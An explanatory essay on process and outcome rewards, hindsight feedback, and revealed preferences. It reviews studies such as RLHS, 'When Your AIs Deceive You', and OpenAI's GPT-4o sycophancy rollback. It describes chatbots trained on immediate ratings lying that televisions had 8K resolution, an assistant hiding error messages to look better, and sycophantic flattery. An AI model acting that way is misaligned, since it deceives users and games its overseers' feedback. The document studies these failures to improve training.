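Emadi gives the example of 10,000 test wafers from a 50-stage semiconductor process, with an initial strength of 0.2. If η is 0.85, the final tests give information about roughly the last 47 stages, but not the first few. If η is 0.90, the range is 72 stages, which covers the whole process. Ten times as many results when η is 0.85 would extend the range by only 14 stages. An inspection partway through restarts the count of stages, as a vocabulary quiz after six weeks might in a language course.

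This limit hides only small effects. With 10,000 pass-or-fail results, the smallest detectable effect of an early step is a change of at most about half a percentage point in the pass rate. A mistake that later steps repair is hard to find, but it also does little damage to the result. The limit matters more when many small effects add up, or when someone cares about the early step for its own sake.

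In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Guo claims that training a verifier, which judges finished chains of reasoning, requires about H/ln H times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, where H is the number of steps. At 20 steps, that is 6.7 times as many. The claim does not cover training a policy. It assumes, plausibly, that different systems can reach the same answers by different reasoning.

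However, the printed proof does not establish the gap. Its upper bound on error with step labels and its lower bound on error with outcome labels both grow in proportion to H and differ only by a logarithmic factor, so H cancels in the comparison. The measured result is better evidence. On mathematics problems with solutions averaging 14.3 steps, Guo found that a verifier needed 4.8 times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels to reduce its error to 15%. This ratio was measured at only one typical length, so it can't confirm the formula.

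### Early experiments in mathematics

Math problems are convenient for comparing the two kinds of reward because a program can check the final answer and a person can check the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared them using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In the outcome version, the model wrote solutions and learned from those that ended in the right answer. In the process version, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

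The two versions gave wrong final answers at similar rates, 23.5% for outcome training and 22.3% for process training. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the process-trained model's. These figures are rough. The first would be 7.9% if both human raters had to find an error and 31.7% if only one did.

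Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models to choose the best of 96 solutions. One learned only from final answers, by predicting after each step whether the solution would end correctly. Its predictions agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Training the language model with this reward model, instead of directly on final answers, reduced the rate of hidden reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. So in 2022, outcome labels could already teach a model something about which steps are good. The researchers warn that this may be specific to the dataset, and it seems most likely where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

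Step labels had a clearer advantage in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 and harder problems from the MATH dataset. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake. A reward model trained on these labels then chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems and picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers.

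Those reward models learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained smaller models on identical solutions, using their best reward model in place of human labellers. Models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Models trained on outcome labels improved noticeably when those labels came from the best reward model instead of a simple answer check, because it caught solutions that had reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Outcome labels therefore did worse partly because the answer check mislabelled some solutions.

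Solutions averaged about 11 labelled steps in the second study and 6 in the first, so longer reasoning might explain why step labels helped more in the second. But Lightman and colleagues also used a stronger base model, harder problems and far more human feedback. Neither study varied length while holding the rest constant.

How a system combines step scores also matters. Emadi describes a process with 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time. On average, 99 of the steps are correct, but the chance that all 100 are correct is only 37%. A system that adds up step scores can therefore favour long solutions that are mostly right but reach the wrong answer. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the estimated probabilities that each step was correct, which heavily penalises a single bad step.

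### Training on results alone

Despite these advantages of step labels, developers of reasoning models moved toward outcome rewards. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, whose reasoning skills came largely from rewards for correct final results in mathematics and programming. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) says R1's success made reinforcement learning an increasingly important part of training language models.

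A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), assigns credit crudely. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight are correct and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25, so correct attempts get 0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25, before rescaling. Every word in an attempt receives the same credit, so a mistake gets 0.75 if the final answer is still correct, and a good step gets −0.25 if the attempt fails. Over many problems, however, good steps appear more often in successful attempts, so their credit accumulates while most of the luck averages out. This is the comparison of 152 students on a much larger scale, and it is practical because a computer can easily check millions of answers.

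More attempts at the same problem help only up to a point. Emadi calculates that if their results have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of attempts is worth no more than five independent ones.

Developers can also turn outcomes into step rewards by restarting the task from different points and measuring how often it succeeds. If 60% of continuations from before step 7 succeed but only 10% from after it do, step 7 was probably a mistake. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding this change in expected success, called the step's advantage, leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Rewarding only the expected success after the step can lead to a worse policy. But restarts don't show whether each step is valid, since later steps can correct a mistake, and developers can't restart a task that spans a year of someone's life.

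Fan and colleagues obtained step-level judgments without restarts or step labels. They trained a language model to read a solution, reason about it, mark each step as right or wrong, and predict whether the final answer was correct. They rewarded the model only for the last prediction. Checking the steps carefully makes that prediction more accurate, so training on outcomes also improved the checking.

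The method worked well in mathematics. Training on 3,200 solutions with only outcome labels raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on a test of finding the first mistake in a solution or recognising that there is none. An older model trained on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* scored 56.5. Two earlier outcome-based methods, applied to the same 3,200 solutions and a closely related model, scored below 29. The large difference between the new method and these two supports Jia and colleagues' suggestion that gaps between outcome and process training may come from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the labels.

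The gains were smaller on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools or searches for information over several turns. Three models located the first error in an average of 45% to 49% of cases, up by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Changes on individual tests ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 17.2.

Fan and colleagues' theory suggests one reason. It puts a lower limit on how much the model's reasoning must reveal about the correctness of the steps:

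information about steps ≥ difficulty − judging error − looseness

All four quantities are in bits. Difficulty is how uncertain the outcome is before the model reasons about it, judging error is the uncertainty corresponding to the model's rate of wrong predictions, and looseness is how uncertain the outcome remains when every step label is known. If half of all attempts succeed, the difficulty is 1 bit. If the steps also fully determine the outcome and the model predicts it wrongly 10% of the time, the limit is 1 − 0.47 − 0, or 0.53 bits. With the same difficulty, if there would be a 20% chance of error even with every step label known, and the model is wrong 20% of the time, the limit is 1 − 0.72 − 0.72, or −0.44 bits. Because this is below zero, the theory no longer guarantees that the model learns anything about the steps.

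A year of language learning is likely to be in the second position, because so much besides the assistant's steps affects the result.

### When there is no answer to check

For a goal such as being able to speak Portuguese in a year, an outcome reward measures the right thing even if nobody foresaw which steps would work. But outcome labels arrive late and are noisy. Learning from them also takes more data as the number of steps grows, and poor coverage in the data can increase the amount needed far more.

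Process rewards avoid waiting for the result, but whoever scores the steps must then judge their long-range effects. This requires some foresight even in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues asked their raters to mark a step as a major mistake if it contained false information or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. The raters could look at a reference solution, which made the second condition fairly easy to apply. Nobody has a reference solution for a person's year, so a rater scoring the step "recommend the evening course" has to predict whether this student will keep attending and whether the lessons will work.

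If that prediction is wrong, the developer has reduced the amount of data needed but introduced a systematic error. Suppose most scorers believe that homework drives students away, when in fact it makes them fluent. Process rewards will then teach the assistant to avoid courses with homework. Outcome reports from a few hundred students could expose the mistake, even if they were too few to train the assistant. They would only need to show whether the attempts with high step scores turned out better, which is much simpler than showing how good each step was.

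Some steps should be scored on their own, whatever they lead to. An assistant might get the student to become fluent by nagging her every evening or by exaggerating how disappointed her in-laws would be if she gave up. An outcome reward based on her conversation test would credit those steps too, just as a final-answer check rewards a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. She can judge immediately whether she minds being treated that way, and her judgment is valid whatever the test result.

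## Judging consequences before they have happened

A student who asks an assistant about language courses can tell at once that she dislikes being nagged, but most of what she wants from the advice will come later. When she rates the advice at the end of the conversation, she is largely rating her forecast of how her year will go. That forecast may be poor, but the bigger risk is that much of the information behind it came from the assistant. Training that rewards high ratings therefore rewards replies that make her expect a good year, whether or not she has one.

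### Foresight and hindsight values

*RLHS* expresses this problem with two quantities. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, including her beliefs about the options, and let s be the state of the world, such as whether the phone app offers any speaking practice. EU(s, z) is the total reward she can expect over the next N steps if the world is in state s and she acts on her state of mind z. Then:

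foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], where s ~ b(z)

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], where s ~ P

E stands for an average, and "s ~ b(z)" means the average covers the states she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks they are. P contains the corresponding probabilities from a separate model of the world. In both formulas, z affects what she does next, because advice works by changing decisions. In the foresight value, z also affects how she imagines the results of those decisions, and the assistant can change what she imagines by talking to her.

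Suppose that, of 100 people like her, 50 would speak Portuguese after a year of the evening course and 20 after a year with the app. A candid reply recommends the course and leaves her expecting a 50% chance of success, while a glowing reply recommends the app and leaves her expecting 80%. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the foresight values are 0.5 for the candid reply and 0.8 for the glowing one, but the true values are 0.5 and 0.2. Training on her immediate feedback would favour the glowing reply, and would then favour any wording that raised her expectation from 80% to 90%.

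Waiting a year before asking her would correct this, and so might simulating the year. The simulation must depend on which option she chose but not on the assistant's claims about that option. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt is one way to ensure this. Even an inaccurate simulator can remove the incentive to exaggerate. If it gives the course a 40% chance of success and the app 30%, both numbers are wrong, but judges who see its outcomes will still tend to prefer the course, and praising the app will not change the 30%. If it wrongly gives the app 45%, however, training will steer students toward the app. The assistant can exploit a systematic error like this by recommending whatever the simulator overrates, but it gains nothing by raising false hopes.

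### Simulated shoppers

The main test of this idea involves shopping. A chatbot gets a table of three products, such as televisions, with their prices and eight features each, some marked as unspecified. The shopper can't see the features and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. After talking to the chatbot, the shopper buys one product or nothing. Buying nothing gives a utility of 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature gives −1. Buying a suitable product gives the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

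A language model with 70 billion parameters played the shopper and compared the service of two chatbots at a time. In ordinary RLHF, it compared them right after the conversation, while in hindsight training it first received information on whether the purchase met the requirement. Each method used 10,000 comparisons.

With ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. One chatbot ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a utility of −0.71, so at least 71% of its customers must have bought something unsuitable. Chatbots trained this way told shoppers that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. With hindsight training, the same chatbot reached a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. Utility still reached 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes. The researchers found the same pattern for restaurant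 recommendations and advice on online courses.

The dishonesty also spread beyond shopping. On a test of recognising made-up answers to general questions, one model scored 57% before training, 50% after ordinary RLHF on shopping conversations and 58% after hindsight training.

### Two hundred real ones

The researchers then recruited 200 people and assigned each to one of 10 shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants chose questions about the required feature or the price, read answers the chatbot had generated beforehand, and decided whether to buy. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate is based on that last choice and is unrelated to the regret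 model of how judges compare clips.

| Average result | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, but the second served people much better. The averages and spreads of the utility scores imply that roughly half of the participants bought an unsuitable product with the first chatbot and roughly one in ten with the second. Collecting more immediate ratings would not have helped, because the worse chatbot was rated slightly higher. The difference was 0.05 points, or about 0.05 standard deviations, so by the rule n = 16/d² a developer would need about 6,400 people per group to detect it, and would then draw the wrong conclusion about which chatbot was better.

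Ordinary RLHF also made the ratings less informative. Users of the hindsight-trained chatbot who gave higher immediate ratings tended to get more utility. Among users of the chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF, ratings and utility were not significantly correlated. A rating, like other surrogates, can therefore be a reasonable guide to the quality of honest advice but stop being one after a developer trains on it.

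The "long term" in this experiment lasted only minutes. Half of the participants finished the whole study, including the second rating, in under five minutes. The television's resolution was fixed before the conversation began, and the chatbot could look it up. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of hidden information and leaves out the effect of elapsed time. The systematic error appeared even at this very short horizon. A specification sheet would have prevented it, but a student choosing a course can't look up how her year will go, because it hasn't happened yet.

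### How much the simulator must know

Hindsight training can also leave the judge unaware of other options. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommends one for $950 and falsely claims that it is the only suitable option, although another with adjustable racks costs $770. The simulated outcome covers only the product the shopper bought, so it would not expose the false claim. Similarly, a student who ends the year speaking some Portuguese may be pleased with a course and never learn that a cheaper one would have taught her more.

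The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. The researchers prove that as N grows, judges who see N steps of the future come arbitrarily close to judges who see all of it. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference remains unseen. Suppose each step is a week and γ is 0.98, so a benefit a year away counts about a third as much as one today. Then 90% remains unseen if the judges see a month ahead, 34% if they see a year, and 4% if they see three years. The theorem assumes that the simulated future is correct, which becomes less plausible with every additional month.

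A shopping simulator only needs to look up a product in a table. A simulator for language courses would have to predict whether a student keeps attending after a bad week, whether the lessons suit her and how often she visits her in-laws. The researchers acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes may need simulations that adapt to the context, and that the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different people. The long-run records needed for a surrogate index could also be used to check a simulator, but they would be just as scarce for that purpose.

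Simulation has one advantage over real hindsight. A student lives through her year only once, so her verdict depends partly on luck, but a simulator can easily run the same year many times and average out the luck.

### When the present is hidden too

Judges can also be wrong about what has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses judges who see only part of an assistant's behaviour. These judges form beliefs about the rest and score the behaviour by its average value under those beliefs. Even with unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then learns how good the behaviour looks to them instead of how good it is.

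Suppose an assistant has to install software, and the judge reads only a log. A success scores 6, a failure with a visible error message scores −5, and skipping the installation scores 0. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure scores −7 because it is harder to fix. If half of all installations fail, the assistant's average score is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5, or 0.5, when errors are visible and −0.5 when it hides them. But a hidden failure leaves an empty log, and the judge may think that the assistant skipped the installation. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, hiding errors appears to score 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 7, or 2.3, on average. Ordinary RLHF then trains the assistant to hide errors, and would do so unless she put that chance above about 71%.

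Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the assistant looks better because the judge overestimates it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the assistant sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she has done and leaves no time to plan the next step. A language assistant could make the same mistake by filling lessons with progress charts.

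They prove that at least one of these faults must appear whenever ordinary RLHF prefers a policy that looks best to a policy that is best, provided that the same situation always looks the same to the judge. The reason is simple arithmetic:

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

The preferred policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down.

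Modelling the judge's beliefs can help. In four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy, a learner given those beliefs found the best policy in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Ambiguity remains an obstacle. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so a learner can infer only the average value the judge gives to the two cases from her choices, however much data it has.

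*RLHS* separates this problem from misprediction, because Lang and colleagues do not consider what users do after the interaction. But the mathematics is nearly the same, since the judge has to guess what she hasn't seen in both cases, whether it is an unread log or the year ahead. Lang and colleagues also describe an unrealistic ideal judge who knows exactly how the assistant behaves and how the world works, and so would give correct feedback without observing anything. A long horizon therefore makes feedback worse to the extent that judges lack this knowledge. A developer can let the judge read the log, but has to wait for the year's events or simulate them.

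### Asking again two days later

The shopping study replaced real consequences with a message on a screen. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead collected second ratings during everyday use. Its browser extension, BITE, recognises chatbot conversations on nine topics, including travel, shopping and homework, and asks the user to rate the answer. When the user later opens an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows the old conversation and asks for a new rating.

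Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which were rated twice, on average 44 hours apart. Between the two ratings, trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. Relevance ratings changed more often, in 54 cases, but a third of those changes were upward. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 cases and rose in 3. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045).

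This is weak evidence. With five independent tests, there is about a 23% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck. The tests also seem to treat each participant as one data point, which is a sensible way to handle repeated ratings from the same person but leaves very little data. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, which would be very strong evidence if each rating counted separately, but the reported p-value is 0.068. The usual approximation for this test gives that value when four people change their ratings, all in the same direction. No comparison group gave second ratings without a related email, so some of the decline could have occurred because unusually high first ratings tend to be followed by lower ones.

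In the interviews, participants attributed their revisions to what they had learned in the meantime rather than to the passage of time. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, and a colleague pointed out that it had been repealed. The participant could have found this error just as easily in the first minute by checking. Another participant raised his ratings of an answer for a school project after reading several papers on the subject. Other revisions required action, as when one person discovered that a recipe was confusing only by cooking it. Answering the study's questions repeatedly also made one participant more suspicious of the chatbot's flattery.

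### Thumbs-up data at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. But this was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't conclude that the ratings alone caused the problem.

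The tests before the release had the same weakness as the ratings. OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response. Two days of wider use showed that this was a mistake.

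The ratings came from real users instead of contractors, but the users still gave them immediately. However, the episode is not clear evidence about long horizons, because experts noticed something before the release and the public noticed within days. A few skilled judges looking for this fault might have caught it without delayed feedback.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was revising its methods "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction. The changes listed in its longer account concern testing and release decisions: tests for sycophancy, an optional trial phase for interested users, and a commitment to block releases over behavioural problems even when user metrics look good. Most of these changes rely on predicting consequences better.

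### Following up on advice

Randomized trials can show what happens after people take an AI's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers measured well-being before and after the conversation and again two to three weeks later, when about 95% of participants returned.

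About 76% of the people who discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice, compared with 60% of the control group, who discussed hobbies and also received suggestions. People followed high-stakes advice about as readily as low-stakes advice. Yet discussing a problem brought no lasting benefit to well-being over discussing hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 points lower on a combined well-being scale. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04.

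In this trial, immediate feelings made the advice look worse than it turned out to be. A developer who trained a chatbot on users' mood straight after a conversation would have taught it to avoid difficult subjects. The shopping experiments showed the opposite error, as people were too pleased at first. Mood and satisfaction are different measures, but both can mislead when used in place of later results.

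People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, and the same was true of people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues note that motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to improve anyway, so this difference does not show that the advice worked. A preference learner that treated "followed the advice and felt better" as a positive label would credit the chatbot with any improvement that came from motivation. Only the trial's comparisons between randomly assigned groups avoid this mistake.

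Chatbots with access to participants' personal details did slightly better than chatbots without them. People followed the personalized advice more often (78% against 74%) and had well-being 0.05 points higher at the follow-up. Their well-being was still no better than that of people who talked about hobbies.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of a long questionnaire, and some had no personal information. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. So the same chatbot can get different ratings on the first and fifth days, even if its answers have not become better suited to the user. Akbulut and colleagues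 also found that seeking advice from AI can affect people's stated willingness to seek it from other people. A rating of a single reply would miss that effect, which also raises the separate problem of AI changing what its users want.

The two trials show that developers could collect delayed feedback and that immediate measures leave things out. Neither trial involved training a model on that feedback, so they don't show that doing so would produce better advice.

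### Should developers train for well-being?

Anderson and colleagues accept that immediate preferences are a reasonable target for coding or summarising, where users can quickly tell whether an answer is good. For personal advice, they want every provider to train and test at least one widely available, optional mode for long-term well-being. Users could also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them.

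The main example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true each time, but over several weeks it can keep the user from facing the situation. A judge who sees one reply at a time has no reason to mark it down.

They suggest three kinds of training signal, in order of cost:

- Judges could score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would first have to check that these scores predict later outcomes.
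- A model could learn to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out.
- Developers could compare whole series of conversations by their results, preferring those that end in less regret or greater clarity.

The signals that are easier to collect are process rewards and surrogates, so they have the risks of both. Only the last option rewards actual outcomes, and it requires follow-up over weeks or months. Anderson and colleagues therefore propose using voluntary follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them.

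One objection is that long-run well-being is too noisy to measure and that trying to measure it would invite surveillance. The British trial supports the concern about noise. A single conversation affected general well-being so little that we could learn almost nothing from individual results about which replies were good. More specific outcomes, such as whether the user had the conversation with her sister that she was dreading, should be easier to link to advice. On privacy, BITE required permission each time it shared browsing records from the period between two ratings. Most participants were comfortable with this, though three of the eight wanted finer control. Longer follow-up is also possible. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial of a well-being app for college students.

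Another objection is that companies can solve the problem through product design, such as better instructions to the model or a "coach" button, without changing how the model is trained. Anderson and colleagues reply that such features will continue to conflict with the model's training to win approval. The events of April 2025 offer some support for both sides. OpenAI reduced much of the harm within hours by changing the model's standing instructions, but it still decided to withdraw the model.

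Critics also worry that an assistant trained for well-being would be intrusive or moralizing and drive users away. Making it an optional mode partly addresses this, because people who just want their requests carried out can leave it off. But users who turn it on may differ from those who don't, so a company could not judge the mode by comparing the two groups. It would have to take users willing to try the mode and turn it on for a random subset of them.

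The hardest objection concerns paternalism. Anderson and colleagues want the assistant to give reasons when it pushes back and to let users overrule it, but they concede that default settings and labels can still steer people. Consent to a well-being mode also doesn't settle what counts as well-being. Anderson and colleagues mention established questionnaires, including one on life satisfaction. People often want to be satisfied with their lives, but a satisfaction score doesn't measure a person's preferences. Someone who gives up a good job to care for her father may score lower for years and never wish she had chosen differently. An assistant trained to raise her score would advise against the decision, while one trained on her own hindsight judgment would learn that it was right for her.

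## When people choose one thing now and want another for later

People also act against their longer-run wishes when they know the consequences. The student with the Portuguese in-laws might sit down for a ten-minute lesson, but open a video feed first and watch for an hour. Nobody misled her about the videos, and she could have predicted that she would regret the hour. But a recommender that learns from behaviour records an hour of watching and no lesson, so it will offer her more videos tomorrow.

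Such systems assume that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. This assumption lets a company learn from engagement, which costs almost nothing to record. Companies have much less data on satisfaction, meaning what users say when asked whether something was worth it to them. That scarcity matters because engagement and satisfaction don't always agree.

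### One user, two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that revealed preference can fail even when a company only wants to make its users happy. It compares the company to a host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

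Their model splits the user of a feed into an impulsive self and a deliberate self. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, and the user then moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. After each item, the deliberate self remains interested with probability q. Items are worth v to it on average while it is interested, and nothing after it loses interest. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. The deliberate self foresees all this and opens the feed only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile.

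On average the user wants 1/(1 − q) items and then watches another p/(1 − p) because she can't stop. This gives:

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 3 and W is 1. The table shows what happens as the feed changes.

| Feed | p | q | Items watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 20 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 28 |
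| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 16 |
| Harder to stop, interesting for less time | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Very hard to stop | 0.95 | 0.9 | 29 | 1 |
| Slightly harder still | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.8 increases her viewing from 10 items to 14 and lowers the value of her visit from 20 to 16. At 0.95 she watches almost three times as much as she did at 0 and gets almost nothing out of it. At 0.96 a visit would leave her worse off, so she stays away. A company that looked only at viewing figures would see steady success until she suddenly left.

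Session lengths can't show which kind of feed she has. They have the same distribution when p = 0.8 and q = 0.9 as when p = 0.9 and q = 0.8. Each session consists of a stretch she wanted and a stretch she didn't, and swapping p and q only swaps the distributions of their lengths, so the distribution of the total stays the same. Even with a billion sessions, the developer couldn't determine from their lengths whether a visit is worth 16 or 1.

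Other evidence can separate the two cases. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, or if many people leave immediately after a suggested break, the feed has probably become harder to stop using rather than better. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that, beyond some length, longer sessions leave users better off if q is greater than p and worse off if p is greater than q. A developer could therefore find out which feed it has by surveying users at the end of some sessions, even if there were too few answers to train a recommender. Conclusions from breaks and similar design changes depend on the developer's assumptions about how the design affects impulses, which can't be learned from the data.

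Engagement is a good guide when no item is very hard to stop and all items have about the same value. It can mislead even when users aren't impulsive, for example if a company replaces one short instructional video with a long series that teaches the same thing. The user keeps watching because she still hasn't learned what she came for.

In this model, the user's whole loss falls within a single session, so a preference with a horizon of one evening can be as hard to infer from behaviour as one with a horizon of a year.

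### Choosing for tonight and choosing for next week

In other settings, time does make a difference. Kleinberg and colleagues cite several studies of real purchases that found inconsistent preferences. In one of them, *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman analysed the records of an online DVD rental service, where customers order films days before they can watch them. Customers kept highbrow films longer than lighter ones. They were also more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented the more highbrow one first. A year later, the same researchers reported that customers of an online grocer ordered a larger share of vegetables and a smaller share of ice cream when delivery was further off.

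A simple formula produces such reversals. Suppose that a reward loses value with delay according to

value now = size / (1 + days of delay)

This is a form of hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the student values a film at 6, which she enjoys the same evening, and a Portuguese lesson at 10, which helps her the next day at lunch with her in-laws. Suppose also that she divides each value by one plus the delay in days. That evening, the film is worth 6 and the lesson 10/2, or 5, so she watches the film. A week earlier, the film is worth 6/8, or 0.75, and the lesson 10/9, or 1.11, so she books the lesson. If each day of delay instead reduced the value by the same percentage, she would make the same choice on both dates.

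A learner that sees only what she does in the evening can't recover her goals. Her choice of the film fits a lesson worth 10 with steep discounting as well as it fits a lesson worth 5 with no discounting. A learner that also sees her bookings, but assumes she discounts by a constant percentage, has to treat either the booking or the film as a mistake. Seeing her choices at several different delays would resolve this part of the difficulty by letting the learner estimate how she discounts.

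Preferences are even harder to infer when people foresee their own weakness. If the student deletes the film app every Monday and watches for three hours on the one evening she reinstalls it, a learner might conclude from the deletions that she dislikes films and from the long session that she loves them. Both behaviors fit the two-selves model, in which a user may avoid a feed because she stays too long.

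Even a learner that knew exactly how she discounts the future would have to decide whether the booking or the evening's choice expresses what she wants. Kleinberg and colleagues side with the deliberate self and call its preferences the "actual" ones. No purchase record could confirm this assumption about which self's interests count.

### What people click and what they say they want

Experiments on recommender systems show how far the two can diverge. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had picked for each user, largely by predicting replies, retweets and similar reactions. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users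 then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

Users rated the tweets the algorithm chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets expressed much more anger and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. The comparison tweets came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, so their choice of accounts alone can't explain the difference.

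In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained separate recommenders on actual and ideal preferences. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 of the articles, and the system recommended one of the other ten. Depending on the group, it recommended the article it predicted the person would most actually want to read, the one it predicted they would most ideally want to read, or a random one. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommenders would choose different articles. For example, the ideal recommender was more likely to suggest an article with personal finance tips, and the actual recommender was more likely to suggest one about a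 paternity scandal.

Participants had to choose to read either the recommended article or a random one from the ten. Of those given an "actual" recommendation, 52% accepted it, compared with 40% of those given an "ideal" one. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen.

| Average answer (scale of 1 to 7) | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading it was enjoyable | 4.02 | 3.52 |
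| Reading it made me better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| My time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| I would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

So people enjoyed the tempting articles more but thought the others had done them more good. A company that maximized clicks would have chosen the actual recommender, although people said they were slightly more likely to return to the ideal one.

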